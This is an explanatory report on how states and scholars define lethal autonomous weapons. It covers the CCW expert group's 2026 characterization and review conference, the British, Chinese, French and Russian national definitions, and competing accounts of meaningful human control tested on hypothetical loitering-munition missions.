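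Ireland had in mind cases like that of the brigade that sends drones to attack a tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. The chair's explanation on the last day does not settle such cases, because it set no limit on the delay or the distance. The first sentence seems to apply once the formation has scattered, since the officers' decision no longer determines which vehicles the drones should hit. But a state that wanted to use the exception could still argue that its officers had chosen the group.

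Subparagraph (a) is also hard to reconcile with the main sentence. The main sentence describes weapons by what they can do, which does not change from one mission to the next, but the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack. If a crew sends a Harpy against one known radar, the aircraft can still hunt for others. Either the Harpy falls outside the description for that flight, or the exception covers only weapons that can do nothing except pursue the target people gave them. On the first reading, states could move a weapon in and out of the rules by changing its orders. The chair called the main sentence and its subparagraphs a single package to be read together, which favours the second reading.

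### The dispute over "lethal"

According to Just Security, some states wanted to confine the description to lethal weapons because the word "lethal" is in the expert group's name and mandate, while others wanted to include non-lethal ones. Panama's delegate argued on 31 August that the word has no legal basis in international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects civilian objects. In Panama's view, covering only weapons that kill would reinterpret existing law.

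The chair had sought a compromise in September 2025, when, according to Reaching Critical Will, a draft explained that "Lethal refers to the capacity to cause death to a person". The draft added that a weapon would still be covered if an army could also use it without killing, for example to damage objects or cause injury. Later that week, the explanation of "lethal" was removed and the provision on non-lethal use was shortened. By December, the examples of damage and injury had returned, in what became subparagraph (b). The weapon's name still included "lethal", but the text did not define the word.

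Several governments were not satisfied. South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence while leaving subparagraph (b) alone. Its delegate thought this would preserve the package, since states had always meant to keep "lethal" in its plain meaning. Ireland replied that the addition would upset the balance. New Zealand's delegate was also cautious, arguing that if states put lethality in the main sentence, they would also have to state that it referred to the weapon's capability, because an individual use might only injure someone or destroy an object.

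The adopted text comes close to that suggestion. It puts "in a way that results in loss of life" in the main sentence, after the words "is capable of", and keeps subparagraph (b). The chair then stated for the record that capability applies to the manner of engagement and that the two provisions belong together. A weapon that can kill is covered even when someone uses it for something else. After a year of redrafting, states had returned to roughly the position of the first September 2025 version, in which "lethal" meant able to cause death.

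Very few weapons fall outside the description on this reading. The Harpy is built to destroy radars, but its warhead can kill the people who operate them. The Phalanx mostly fires at missiles, but it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. A machine that caught small drones in nets would probably be excluded. So might an autonomous laser that could blind people but not kill them, although the 1995 protocol already prohibits blinding lasers. Panama's objection still holds for weapons like the laser, because injuries matter in law as much as Panama assumes, but it applies to few weapons.

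It would be much larger if "results in loss of life" referred to what happens in each attack. A government could then claim that a weapon it aimed only at equipment was not lethal. Subparagraph (b) and the chair's statement both count against that claim. The statement is clearer, but it was made orally and is not part of paragraph 25, so a government that wanted the narrower reading could try to argue from the text alone.

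### What kind of text it is

Paragraph 25 is not legally binding. The chair called it a "working characterization", and the group's mandate left the legal form of any instrument open. Ireland's delegate had told the group that it was futile to look for a watertight description before negotiations began.

The group's agreed conclusions can still gain legal weight. Just Security notes that they might form the basis of a treaty or contribute to customary international law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. For now, a government can cite paragraph 25 as evidence of what other governments were willing to accept.

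Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate declared that the elements create no new obligations and that Türkiye's acceptance did not acknowledge them as settled customary law. Türkiye reads "must" in the report as referring to duties that each state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want the report to subject it to any duty from that treaty. It regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The chair agreed to put the statement on the record, and the United Nations transcribed it.

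After the last week of talks, the description was still broader than some governments had wanted, but other parts of the report had been cut. Human Rights Watch attributes the cuts to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version doesn't mention design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria's delegate said the following week that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but that it was solid enough to negotiate on.

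These cuts affect how much paragraph 25 can achieve. A wide description brings more weapons under whatever rules follow it, but a state gives up little by accepting that description if the rules mostly restate its existing duties. This may help explain why governments that had resisted new law could join the consensus.

### The review conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which left drafters free to reopen paragraph 25 even after an endorsement. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the group's work would continue, which gave every party a veto over the next mandate.

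By then a majority of the parties wanted to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch put it at 76, of which 70 were among the convention's 128 parties. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. These figures measure slightly different things, since a state can favour a binding instrument without accepting this text as its basis, or without being a party to the CCW.

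Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that further discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could command broad support. China hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. Russia also wanted the expert group to continue, but as a forum for discussion, and its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. All four welcomed the report or praised the work behind it, according to the United Nations transcript.

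Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, and the conference ended a day late. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. On the morning of Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They may later adopt it as a binding protocol, but they did not commit to doing so.

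Other coverage supports this account. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the result, and that the parties did not decide whether future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the same two countries for the lack of a treaty mandate.

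Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". That is somewhat harsh, because the previous mandate asked experts for elements of an instrument and the new one asks for the instrument itself. But the criticism is fair on the point that matters most to campaigners, since any party can still block agreement on a text, and later on its legal form.

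Paragraph 25 is the obvious starting point for the planned instrument, since it is the only description the group has agreed by consensus, but its wording may change. Løvold describes the instrument as having no clear content, and the governments that wanted "designed to", a firmer reference to killing or a time limit on the exception for chosen targets can all raise these points again. They may also press harder than before, because wording that was only descriptive in September could determine which weapons a state has to regulate.

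States that want a treaty have other routes. Under the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and Just Security wrote before the September session that such a majority probably already existed. These states could also move the talks to the UN General Assembly or to a separate process that does not need consensus. The main military powers might then stay away, and allies fighting together could be bound by different rules, with different definitions of the weapons covered.

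## National definitions that cover only fully autonomous weapons

Several governments that accepted paragraph 25 in 2026 had spent years defending much narrower definitions, and they may defend them again when states work on the new instrument. These definitions cover a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself only if it also, for example, understands a commander's purpose, sets its own objectives or cannot be stopped.

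In March 2023 the expert group's chair compiled the competing definitions in a "Non-exhaustive Compilation of Definitions and Characterizations" (CCW/GGE.1/2023/CRP.1). UNODA's *What are LAWS?* refers readers to it for an overview. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, summarises later submissions from governments.

The definitions differ in their criteria as well as in how demanding they are. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes approaches centred on technology, on people and on tasks. The older British definition was mainly about technology, since it depended on how much a machine could understand. Whether a chain of command still controls the weapon is the test in the French definition, which is therefore mainly about people.

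### The British test of higher-level intent

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Its later doctrine manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, kept this requirement. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee quotes the manual as requiring a fully autonomous weapon both to understand higher-level intent and to be able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control.

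A Harpy's crew tells it which radar signals to look for. A weapon that met the British test would need only the mission's purpose, such as protecting a group of aircraft on their way to a target. It could then work out for itself whether to jam, decoy or attack the enemy's radars.

The ministry contrasted such machines with automated systems, which follow predefined rules. It reasoned that anyone who knows the rules can predict what an automated system will do. This is only partly true, because a Harpy's crew knows its rules but still may not know which radar it will hit. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021), British officials concluded from their definitions that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist" and that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion.

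Watts lists two objections to the test: it set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar, and it differed from the definitions many other states used. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, adds that the test seemed to require something close to general artificial intelligence and ignored the weapons states were actually developing.

The technical part of this criticism is weaker now that developers propose AI agents for military planning, because a weapon that works from a stated purpose is easier to imagine than it was in 2011. But the test still measures how sophisticated a weapon is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. For example, a crude drone that attacked every warm object it detected would not count as autonomous under it.

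Britain has since moved away from the test. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, welcomed some flexibility in a new ministry paper on human-machine teaming. It thought pressure from campaigners and members of parliament had probably caused the change. The ministry later withdrew the manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and the manual's web page lists *UK Air Power* as the replacement.

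The government was slower to choose a new definition. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt an operational one, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. When the Lords debated the matter in 2024, the government was still reluctant to adopt even a working definition, Computer Weekly reported. In Geneva, however, Britain again co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2025, which Reaching Critical Will lists among that year's documents. In 2026 Britain joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which does not require a weapon to understand anyone's intent.

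### China's five conditions

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation said it did not support a ban on developing or producing such weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

China's position paper from that month, which Lawfare quotes, listed five features that characterise lethal autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the list almost unchanged but applies it to a smaller group it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

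| Condition | What China's 2022 paper requires | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it | Weapons with a less-than-lethal payload |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Weapons that a person guides or corrects during the task |
| No termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | Weapons with a working stop button |
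| Indiscriminate killing | Killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Weapons that attack only certain kinds of target |
| Evolution | Learning from the environment and gaining abilities beyond what people expect | Weapons whose software stays fixed after launch |

Wyatt notes that China did not say whether a "task" is a single decision to use force or a whole mission. The termination condition excludes the Phalanx because its operators can override it. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to them would add little.

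The 2022 paper proposes a ban, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, that would cover only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". It introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", so China could later ask for a sixth characteristic.

In the same paper, acceptable autonomous weapons may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. People can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

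Some weapons would fit neither of China's two categories. An example would be a drone that an army cannot recall after launch, but that attacks only vehicles and runs software that never changes. It would not be "unacceptable" because it lacks two of the five features, and it would not be "acceptable" because nobody can suspend it. China's paper contains no rule for such a weapon, although China considers the inability to stop a weapon alarming.

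*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy, found that China's contributions to the 2025 sessions kept the list's cumulative threshold. In October 2025, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had sought consensus on characterisations and scope. In November, China abstained when 156 states in a General Assembly committee voted in favour of completing the elements of an instrument.

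China accepted the broad description of these weapons in paragraph 25, but it can still insist that a ban apply only to those that meet all five conditions. The 2022 paper allows for this, noting that its two categories would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS.

### France's full and partial autonomy

France's first definition was almost as strict as China's. *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016) describes it as requiring a lethal autonomous weapon to be mobile, to be able to adapt to its surroundings and to the behaviour of those around it, and to select a target and fire a lethal munition without any human supervision or validation. A weapon had to meet all of these conditions, so a fixed gun turret would not have qualified, because it could not move.

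In 2021 France started to distinguish full from partial autonomy. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* rejected fully autonomous weapons and accepted partially autonomous ones under certain conditions. The government adopted the distinction in its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), which it submitted to the expert group.

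In that paper, a fully autonomous lethal weapon is one that acts with neither human supervision nor dependence on a chain of command. It must also be able either to set its own objectives or to change its programme or mission without human validation.

A partially autonomous lethal weapon may make decisions in critical functions, including identifying and engaging targets, but only within a framework that commanders have set. France wants states to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. The rules would not cover remotely piloted weapons, "automated" systems or non-lethal weapons.

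The proposal annexed to France (2024), which Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway also supported, goes further. It covers lethal systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. It would ban such a weapon on any one of four grounds:

- The weapon is inherently indiscriminate or cannot tell civilians from combatants.
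- Its users cannot anticipate, limit and control its effects as the law requires.
- It operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.
- It is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

Full autonomy is now one of several reasons for a ban. A drone that never changes its mission could still be illegal under the second ground. For weapons that remain lawful, states would have to control or limit things such as the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. The proposal still excludes automated systems but does not define them. A government could try to use that exclusion by calling a weapon automated because it follows fixed rules, as Britain once did.

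France still uses the language of full autonomy. Its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General cited a declaration from that year's AI summit in Paris. The 28 countries that supported the declaration undertook not to let a weapon operating totally outside human control and a responsible chain of command make life-and-death decisions. France is also among the 39 parties to the convention named in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), while Britain, China and Russia are not.

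Critics object to where France draws the line. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 2* quotes the group Article 36, which called a weapon completely outside human control a "fantastical and unhelpful" basis for a boundary. This objection is weaker against the 2024 proposal than it was when full autonomy was the only ground for a ban.

In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, the French member of parliament Pribetich (2026) makes the more practical objection that the distinction is too formal and open to evasion. States could build weapons just below the threshold and keep the ability to increase their autonomy quickly in wartime, much as a country can stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. Pribetich acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but the risk is real because a software change may be enough to move a weapon past the threshold.

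Pribetich also describes permitted weapons as ones for which a human makes the final decision to engage. The 2024 proposal is less clear, because it requires people to take "critical decisions" about force but would permit weapons that can apply force without further intervention. A commander's decision to launch might therefore satisfy this requirement.

### Russia's exclusion of munitions

Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a fully autonomous, unmanned technical device, other than a munition, that is meant to carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. It submitted a paper on a working definition in 2018 and another on its general approach in 2024. Reaching Critical Will lists both, the second in its *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

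A device must meet all of these conditions to fall under the definition. A device that a person merely supervises may fall outside it, because supervision arguably counts as involvement. The device need not learn, set its own goals or understand a commander's intent.

The exclusion of munitions may matter most. A government could apply it to loitering munitions, including Russia's own V2U. The exclusion would not apply to an otherwise identical drone that dropped a bomb and flew home, although the danger to people below would be much the same.

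Russia joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which does not exclude munitions. But it opposed new restrictions at the time, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it would agree to equally broad wording in a treaty.

### How added conditions shrink a definition

Requiring several conditions at once narrows a definition. Suppose each of five conditions holds for half of 32 autonomous weapons, independently of the others. The first condition leaves 16 weapons, the second 8, the third 4, the fourth 2 and the fifth 1. If meeting any one condition were enough, 31 of the 32 would qualify.

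Even if each of the five conditions held for 80 per cent of the weapons, only about a third would meet all five, assuming the conditions are independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

In practice, the conditions are not independent. A weapon that learns in unexpected ways is probably also more likely to hit the wrong targets, so the class of covered weapons may shrink more slowly than in the example. But adding a condition never enlarges the class, which can be no larger than the group of weapons that meets the rarest condition. If none of the 32 weapons evolves beyond human expectations, China's ban covers none of them, even if all 32 are lethal and impossible to stop.

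### Arguments over a high threshold

Supporters of a narrow definition want to protect defensive weapons that armed forces have used for decades. China warned in its 2022 paper that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine legitimate defence. This concern is reasonable because states that use the Phalanx, for example, are unlikely to give up a gun that protects their sailors.

A high threshold excludes naval guns like the Phalanx for a reason unrelated to their safety. According to Sari, such systems have so far mainly attacked targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Those targets and surroundings make the gun relatively safe. The British test would have excluded the gun because it does not understand intent, and would have excluded a drone hunting for vehicles in a town for the same reason. Sari expects machine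 learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more environments, which would make differences in targets and surroundings more important. Drafters can protect naval guns with an exclusion clause or lighter rules, as the American directive does in its approval process, without also exempting the drone.

Another argument for a narrow ban is that a treaty needs the countries that make these weapons to join. In 2018 France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. If these countries would join only a narrow ban, it might do more good than a broad one without them.

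Narrow definitions have not yet led the major powers to agree. China has offered its limited ban since 2018, but the United States and Russia still voted against the General Assembly text in 2025. France came to support a binding protocol while widening what it would cover. All of these governments then let paragraph 25 pass, although its description does not require a weapon to evolve, understand intent or be impossible to stop. They can therefore accept a broad description, though perhaps only while it is not binding.

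Reaching Critical Will accuses some states of prolonging the search for a definition to prevent new rules. Their motives are hard to prove, but China wants consensus on characterisations and scope before negotiating, so a dispute over definitions can delay a treaty indefinitely.

The best argument for a high threshold is that it addresses the weapons people fear most. A machine that chose its own objectives and could not be stopped would be worse than a Harpy, and it makes sense to ban such machines before anyone builds one. The ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting early.

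Critics reply that a government can support such a ban without giving up any weapon it would use. Wyatt thinks it highly unlikely that a state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate or take over. By contrast, lasers that could blind soldiers already existed when states banned them in 1995, so governments gave up something they could have used.

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, illustrates how little such a ban might restrict. On the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent because the proposed ban did not cover development and would cover a swarm's use only if the swarm met all five conditions.

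As AI improves, machines that plan and adapt are becoming more practical, which may weaken the objection that nobody is building fully autonomous weapons. A ban on such weapons could then be useful as one prohibition among several, as in the 2024 French proposal. But a treaty that covered only fully autonomous weapons would leave supervised weapons without any new rules. Under China's five conditions, even a weapon that nobody could stop would fall outside the ban if it attacked only certain targets or if its software did not evolve.

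## What meaningful human control means

China and France both define the weapons they would ban partly by a lack of human control, but neither definition specifies how much control is enough. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over the use of force, not just a formal role. The phrase dates from 2013 and is still used. The Geneva drafts use other wording, but the European Parliament has adopted the phrase, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement published during the November review conference, urged states to preserve such control.

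### The origin of the phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the campaign group Article 36, compared this pledge with the defence ministry's doctrine. A doctrine note from 2011 described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided someone could show that the system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

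The group Article 36 concluded that the pledge of human control meant little until the government explained it. Even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense, because somebody always sets some parameters of its mission. The group asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The term "control" replaced the usual talk of people in or on the loop. In 2014, UNIDIR found "control" more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment". "Oversight" is similarly passive, since a person can oversee a weapon by watching a screen and writing a report afterwards, whereas someone in control can also change what happens.

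"Meaningful" excludes control that exists only in form. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop and causes every shot, but a wire between the light and the gun would have the same effect. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers. But *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) points out that the pilot also knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the general situation, and can judge whether to fire.

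The group Article 36 (2016) treated the choice of adjective as secondary. It acknowledged that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would all raise the same question of what people have to do. It preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" suggests a standard that changes with the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" imply that control is judged by its results.

The words "individual attacks" apply human control at the level the law regulates, since commanders must judge each attack by the circumstances at the time. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 feared that armed forces would broaden the concept of an attack as weapons became able to operate for longer and over wider areas. A commander could then make one legal judgement about a whole campaign, considering the total harm to civilians but not the harm from each strike. Many people who later adopted the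 phrase "meaningful human control" left out "individual attacks". UNIDIR found that some speakers meant control over weapon systems, while others meant control over critical functions or attacks. These are different requirements. For example, an officer who can switch a weapon off has control over the weapon, but may know nothing about the attack it is making.

### Three versions of a search for radars

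Several authors have tried to specify what meaningful human control requires, and their accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same mission. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition like the Harpy to destroy enemy air-defence radars.

In the short search, the munition cannot be recalled and has twenty minutes over a small area of empty desert that a reconnaissance aircraft has just photographed.

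In the long search, the weapon has six hours to cover a large area with several towns, and again nobody can recall it. After four hours, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital.

In the button search, the munition searches the same area for the same six hours, but an operator must approve each attack over a radio link. The operator sees only the message "target found".

These missions are invented, so the verdicts on them are inferences from the criteria in each account.

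### What people need to know before they attack

In 2013, Article 36 initially set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

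Three years later the group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the researcher Heather Roff expanded the list. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention
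- accountability to a certain standard.

A weapon is reliable in this sense if it seldom fails and is designed to fail safely. It is transparent if the people who use it, and not only engineers, can understand what it is doing. Roff and Moyes apply the elements before, during and after the use of force, so designers, trainers and investigators all contribute to control. They also allow "another system, process, or human" to make the timely intervention. This fits awkwardly with human control, because one machine can stop another without a person having judged the attack.

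According to Article 36, a weapon is generally under less control when it operates over a larger area or for longer in an equally complex environment, because people and objects move and the commander's own aims may change. The environment also affects control, since a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

On this account, the short search is probably under meaningful human control. The long search is not, because by the time the munition reaches the hospital, the officer's information is hours old and nobody can intervene. However, the group sets no time limit and says only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" when a weapon operates for longer. In the button search, the operator can intervene but lacks the information needed to decide whether to do so.

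Horowitz and Scharre worked in the other direction. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today, and asked what makes human control over those weapons meaningful. They found three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
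- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the analysts and lawyers who selected it, and each of them is responsible for their own part. Control also does not require a way to stop the weapon after launch. On this view, trained operators have effective control over a fire-and-forget missile if they understand its limits and how it will behave in a given environment.

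The short search clearly meets these conditions. The long search probably fails because the officer cannot know enough about the towns six hours ahead. The lack of a recall function would not by itself make it fail. If the officer had good grounds to expect that no radar would come near civilians all day, Horowitz and Scharre could accept the mission, but Article 36 would probably still want some way to stop it.

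### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account that puts less weight on what the operator does at the moment of attack. It adapts a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about the control that makes people responsible for their everyday actions. The paper argues that a person can be in the loop, and even cause the result, without having the relevant kind of control. The person may lack information or options, be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

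The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends on how far the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and aims. Engineers, by contrast, usually think of control as a causal link, in which an operator moves a lever and the machine reacts.

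In the radar mission, the officer wants to destroy radars but has a strong reason to spare one beside a hospital. The munition dives onto that one too because its signal is identical to the others. The long search therefore fails the tracking condition, even though the munition works as its makers intended. The short search arguably passes, but mainly because the officer chose an empty area.

The tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to a passage quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians that applies the theory to medical software, the outcome must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designed the system or interacts with it. That person must understand what the machine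 can do and that they are answerable for it.

The long search can meet the tracing condition while failing the tracking condition. If its officer fully understood the munition, knew about the towns and launched it anyway, the officer can be held responsible. A munition with a learned model of its surroundings might recognise the hospital and not attack it, which would improve tracking. But tracing would fail if neither the designers nor the officer understood how it made that distinction. Better AI could therefore strengthen tracking while weakening tracing.

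The tracking condition can be hard to apply because the people who design and use a weapon may have different reasons. The manufacturer may have designed the munition to attack every matching signal, while the officer wants it to spare some. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the weapon tracks them.

### Who chooses the target

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that highly autonomous systems can remain under human control. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini are less accommodating. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), they derive what control requires from three roles that people must play. First, a person must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Second, people must be involved so that someone can be held responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law.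 Third, a moral agent, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

To decide how much control these roles require, they adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
| L2 | Chooses which target to attack | Suggests alternative targets |
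| L3 | Approves the attack beforehand | Selects the target |
| L4 | Supervises and can abort | Selects and attacks |
| L5 | Defines the mission at activation | Selects and attacks without further human involvement |

Armed forces would have to operate at L1 or L2 by default. States could agree on exceptions, written as rules about the mission, its location and how the weapon works. L3 might be enough if planners have already chosen the target, or if no civilians are present, as with a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone. L4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they should always move the requirement back towards L1 or L2.

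The level of human control alone does not guarantee good decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine uncritically. They want weapons to explain in understandable terms why they propose a target, but acknowledge that this is hard to achieve with neural networks.

The long search is at L5 and fails. The short search also fails, even though the desert is empty, at least until states agree on an exception for it. The button search reaches L3, which is still below the default, and approval by an uninformed operator defeats the purpose of requiring it. To comply, the munition would have to report the radars it found and let an informed operator choose one.

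That may be impossible when the enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for building such a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini have a good argument for a strict rule on long searches, because the conditions that justified the launch can change while the munition circles. The argument is much weaker for a twenty-minute search over empty desert. Their rule is based on whether a munition can loiter, but the danger depends more on how long it loiters and what is below it.

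### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and the interaction

Control can also come from restrictions that people set in advance. A 2020 study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC divided practical measures into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and measures for human-machine interaction. Limits on the weapon include the types of target it may attack and how long it may operate. An army can limit the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. Measures for human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

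UNIDIR had discussed many of these measures in 2014 and noted how they might fail. A time limit would restrict very little if an army could reactivate the weapon each time the limit expired. Armed forces have also often used weapons in places and for purposes their designers never intended, so a promise to keep a weapon at sea or in the desert is less reassuring.

The division shows that one kind of limit can partly replace another. The short search has tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings and almost no interaction after launch, while the button search relies almost entirely on interaction. But listing the measures doesn't establish how many are enough.

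Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI a year later, came closer to a test. They concluded that lawful use requires the ability to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, to manage its operation in line with the rules on attacks, and to trace its operation and effects back to the people responsible. In the long search, the officer can foresee that the munition will attack a matching radar but not what will be next to it, and cannot limit the attack once the situation changes.

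The table puts the results side by side.

| Account | Short search | Long search | Button search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably met | Not met | Not met |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Met | Probably not met | Not met |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Arguably met | Not met | Not met |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Met | Met if the officer understood the weapon | Met through the officer, not the operator |
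| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not met without an agreed exception | Not met | Not met |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Met | Not met | Not met |

The accounts agree more than their different terms suggest. None accepts the button search as meaningful human control, even though it is the only version in which a person approves every attack. All require someone to be answerable, and nearly all depend on what people know about the place where the weapon will operate.

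The main disagreement is over whether, in the short search, good information and tight limits before launch can replace a human choice of each target. They can, at least in an empty desert, if the purpose of control is to prevent unlawful harm. But if control is required because a moral agent must decide on each use of force, a human has to choose each target no matter how safe the mission is.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

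The American directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States and Israel have preferred this kind of wording to "meaningful human control". According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the two phrases seem to aim at the same idea, but "control" is more likely to ensure that people can reverse a machine's decision.

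Horowitz and Scharre list the practical safeguards that the 2012 directive attached to the phrase, including realistic testing, understandable interfaces, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, and training. These safeguards closely resemble Horowitz and Scharre's own third component and much of what Article 36 asks of the technology.

Judgement differs from control after launch, because judgement can be complete before the weapon leaves the ground. The officer in the long search has decided how, when, where and why to use the munition, and the Pentagon could find that judgement appropriate even though nobody can stop the attack on the radar by the hospital. Israel went further and argued that the design, testing and deployment of weapons already involve appropriate human judgement, so a separate requirement of control was unnecessary. But an engineer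 who tests a munition cannot judge whether a radar will be next to a hospital two years later.

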